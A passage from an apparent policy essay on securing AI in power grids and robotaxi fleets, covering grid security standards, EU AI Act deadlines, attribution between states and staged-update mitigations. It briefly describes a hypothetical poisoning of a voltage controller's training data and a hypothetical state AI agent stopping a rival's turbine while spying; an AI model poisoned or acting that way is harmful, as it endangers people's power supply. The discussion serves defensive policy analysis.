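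FERC's *Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standard CIP-003-11* (2026) addresses coordinated attacks on many low-impact sites, like the one on Polish wind and solar farms. But NERC's *Critical Infrastructure Protection Roadmap* (2026) found that the stricter rules still do not cover most operational technology on the grid. The standards do not cover virtual power plants or networks of car chargers at all, though learned controllers could arrive there soonest. According to the American Public Power Association, NERC vice president Soo Jin Kim acknowledged that the grid is changing faster than the standards.

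A contributor to Energy Central pointed out that most of the standards are older than generative AI and neither permit nor forbid it. Utilities must still apply the general rules when they use AI. Ampyx Cyber's *FERC 2026 CIP Audit Findings* reported that auditors had raised concerns about what AI tools could access. Utilities must also track changes to their software against an approved baseline, but Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Management for Utilities* warned that a supplier can update a model and change its behaviour without altering that baseline. A model that passed its tests might therefore behave differently later without the utility having approved a change.

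*CIP Roadmap* (Buchanan, 2026) presented an industry survey in which utilities ranked attacks on AI tools 18th of 21 security risks, with supply chains first and ransomware second. That ranking is reasonable while weak passwords remain common and few learned models control equipment, but it could change quickly. In a hypothetical case from NERC's *2025 Emerging Security Risks Survey Supplemental Information* (2025), someone corrupts the training data of an automated voltage system. The system repeatedly changes the settings of several transformers, and some customers lose power.

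NERC is working on stronger logins for low-impact sites, encryption on public networks and rules for cloud services. Buchanan's July 2026 list of changes to the standards does not mention AI, but the cloud rules could still cover some AI suppliers. Morgan Lewis' *Rethinking CIP Compliance for Cloud and Emerging Technologies* (2026) describes a proposed parallel set of standards for services that other companies run.

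### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act classifies some AI as high-risk, including safety components used to manage road traffic or supply electricity, water, gas or heating. Suppliers of high-risk systems will have to protect them against adversarial examples and corrupted training data, keep logs, and design them so that people can oversee them without trusting them too much. These duties address several weaknesses of immature components.

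The EU AI Act's specific requirements for AI components in power grids were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amendment that took effect in late July delayed them to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Energy companies still have general cybersecurity duties under other EU laws.

Even then, the Act will not cover every model in a control centre. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) notes that some AI in critical infrastructure is not classified as high-risk. A tool used only for cybersecurity, such as a detector of false meter readings, does not count as a safety component, and a demand forecast might not either.

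Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* also describes a grace period for systems already on the market. A utility that installs a controller before December 2027 may therefore avoid the new requirements until someone significantly changes the controller's design. Some AI inside regulated products has until 2 August 2028 to comply, but cars mostly fall under separate vehicle law.

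### Measures between states

Governments could also agree in advance on ways to help determine whether an incident was an attack or an accident, such as keeping protected event records. For example, a utility could calculate a short digital fingerprint of its logs every minute and send it to an outside custodian. Logs altered later would no longer match their fingerprints. The custodian would learn nothing about the grid from the fingerprints alone.

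The method can't show that the meter readings were accurate when the utility recorded them. To convince a rival, a government would also have to hand over the logs themselves. It might refuse because the logs could reveal weaknesses in its grid, and the utility might object because they could expose its negligence.

A joint investigation could reduce doubt about the cause and the culprit, because each side would see the same evidence. But after explosions damaged the Nord Stream gas pipelines in September 2022, Sweden declined to join a formal investigation team with Denmark and Germany, citing the secrecy of national security information. If friendly neighbours can't share such evidence, rivals will find it much harder. A guilty government also has a reason to refuse an investigation, or to join it and obstruct it. A neutral team of engineers with access only to the damaged equipment might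 be more acceptable, but it would probably learn more about how the failure happened than about who ordered it.

Crisis communication channels mainly reduce doubt about intent. In 2013 the United States and Russia set up a direct line for cyber incidents. If a government's AI agent stopped a turbine by mistake, the government could use such a line to explain what had happened and promise to withdraw the agent, but it would have to admit to spying. The other side might also refuse to answer. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the US defence secretary.

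The UN norm against damaging critical infrastructure reduces doubt about how others will interpret an attack. In 2015, experts from 20 countries, including the United States, Russia and China, agreed that states should not violate international law by intentionally damaging infrastructure that serves the public. A government that cuts power to a rival's city therefore can't easily claim it expected no objections.

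The norm is voluntary and doesn't help identify the attacker. It covers only intentional damage, so a state can say it was only spying or its agent malfunctioned. Governments may resist a binding version with inspections because they want to keep the option of attacking an enemy's grid in a war. The first blackout in Ukraine happened months after the experts agreed on the norm.

### The case against delay

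Delaying AI in vehicles also leads to more deaths. About 39,000 people died on American roads in 2024, nearly all in crashes involving human drivers. Waymo reported that in 127 million driverless miles up to September 2025, its cars had 91% fewer serious-injury crashes and 80% fewer injury crashes overall than human drivers would have had in the same areas.

If robotaxis took over 1% of American driving and cut deaths on those miles by 80%, they would save about 310 lives a year. A fleet-wide disaster once every ten years would have to kill more than 3,000 people to cancel out that benefit. Anyone who wants to wait until the cars are secure against every attack would have to justify those 310 deaths a year.

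The crash figures come from one company in a limited number of cities. They also provide little direct evidence about deaths, because American traffic kills about 1.2 people per 100 million miles, and at that rate we would expect only one or two deaths if humans had driven the same distance. But serious injuries fell by enough that a substantial reduction in deaths is likely.

AI also has benefits for grids. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), from the Texas grid operator ERCOT, describes more accurate forecasts and faster advice for operators during critical moments. If a region that needs 10,000 megawatts could reduce its typical forecast error from 3% to 2%, its typical shortfall on days when demand exceeds the forecast would shrink by about 100 megawatts. Utilities also need AI to find flaws in their software before attackers do.

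Supporters of early deployment can add that some faults appear only in real use. Waymo learned how its fleet behaved in a large blackout by operating in one. Delaying deployment also wouldn't make the grid safe, because most of the recent attackers got in through exposed devices and weak passwords.

### Why a good average is not enough

Waymo's 127 million miles provide a lot of evidence about ordinary crashes but very little about a failure that affects every car. The relevant measure for that kind of failure is how long the fleet has operated. Waymo has offered driverless rides to the public since October 2020, about six years, with no known case of its whole fleet crashing. If such a disaster happened once every two years on average, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing none in six years, so the record can't confidently rule out even that high a rate.

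Past experience is an even weaker guide to deliberate attacks. An attacker can wait until a fleet is large enough to be worth attacking, or until a crisis makes the disruption more useful. The risk can therefore rise as the number of cars grows, even if each car drives more safely.

Comparing the lives saved and lost in crashes also leaves out the danger of retaliation. A fleet failure that killed 50 people would be a small loss compared with the lives robotaxis could save over several years. But if it happened during a military standoff, a government might blame a rival and retaliate, and the resulting conflict could kill far more people. The probability of this may be very low, but it can't be estimated from crash statistics.

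Companies can reduce the risk of a fleet-wide failure while keeping most of the benefits of deployment. A robotaxi company with 1,000 cars could send each update to 50 of them first and wait a week before updating the rest. A fault that appeared immediately would then stop 50 cars instead of 1,000. But security fixes would take longer to reach the other cars, and an intruder could plant a fault that stayed hidden until the whole fleet had the update.

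The company that runs a virtual power plant could limit how fast its devices respond. For a fleet of 60,000 home batteries, a limit of 30 megawatts per minute would spread a sudden loss of 300 megawatts over ten minutes, giving the grid operator time to start other power stations. The limit would have to be built into the batteries, where an intruder in the company's servers couldn't remove it. It would also slow the batteries' response when the grid operator suddenly needed them.
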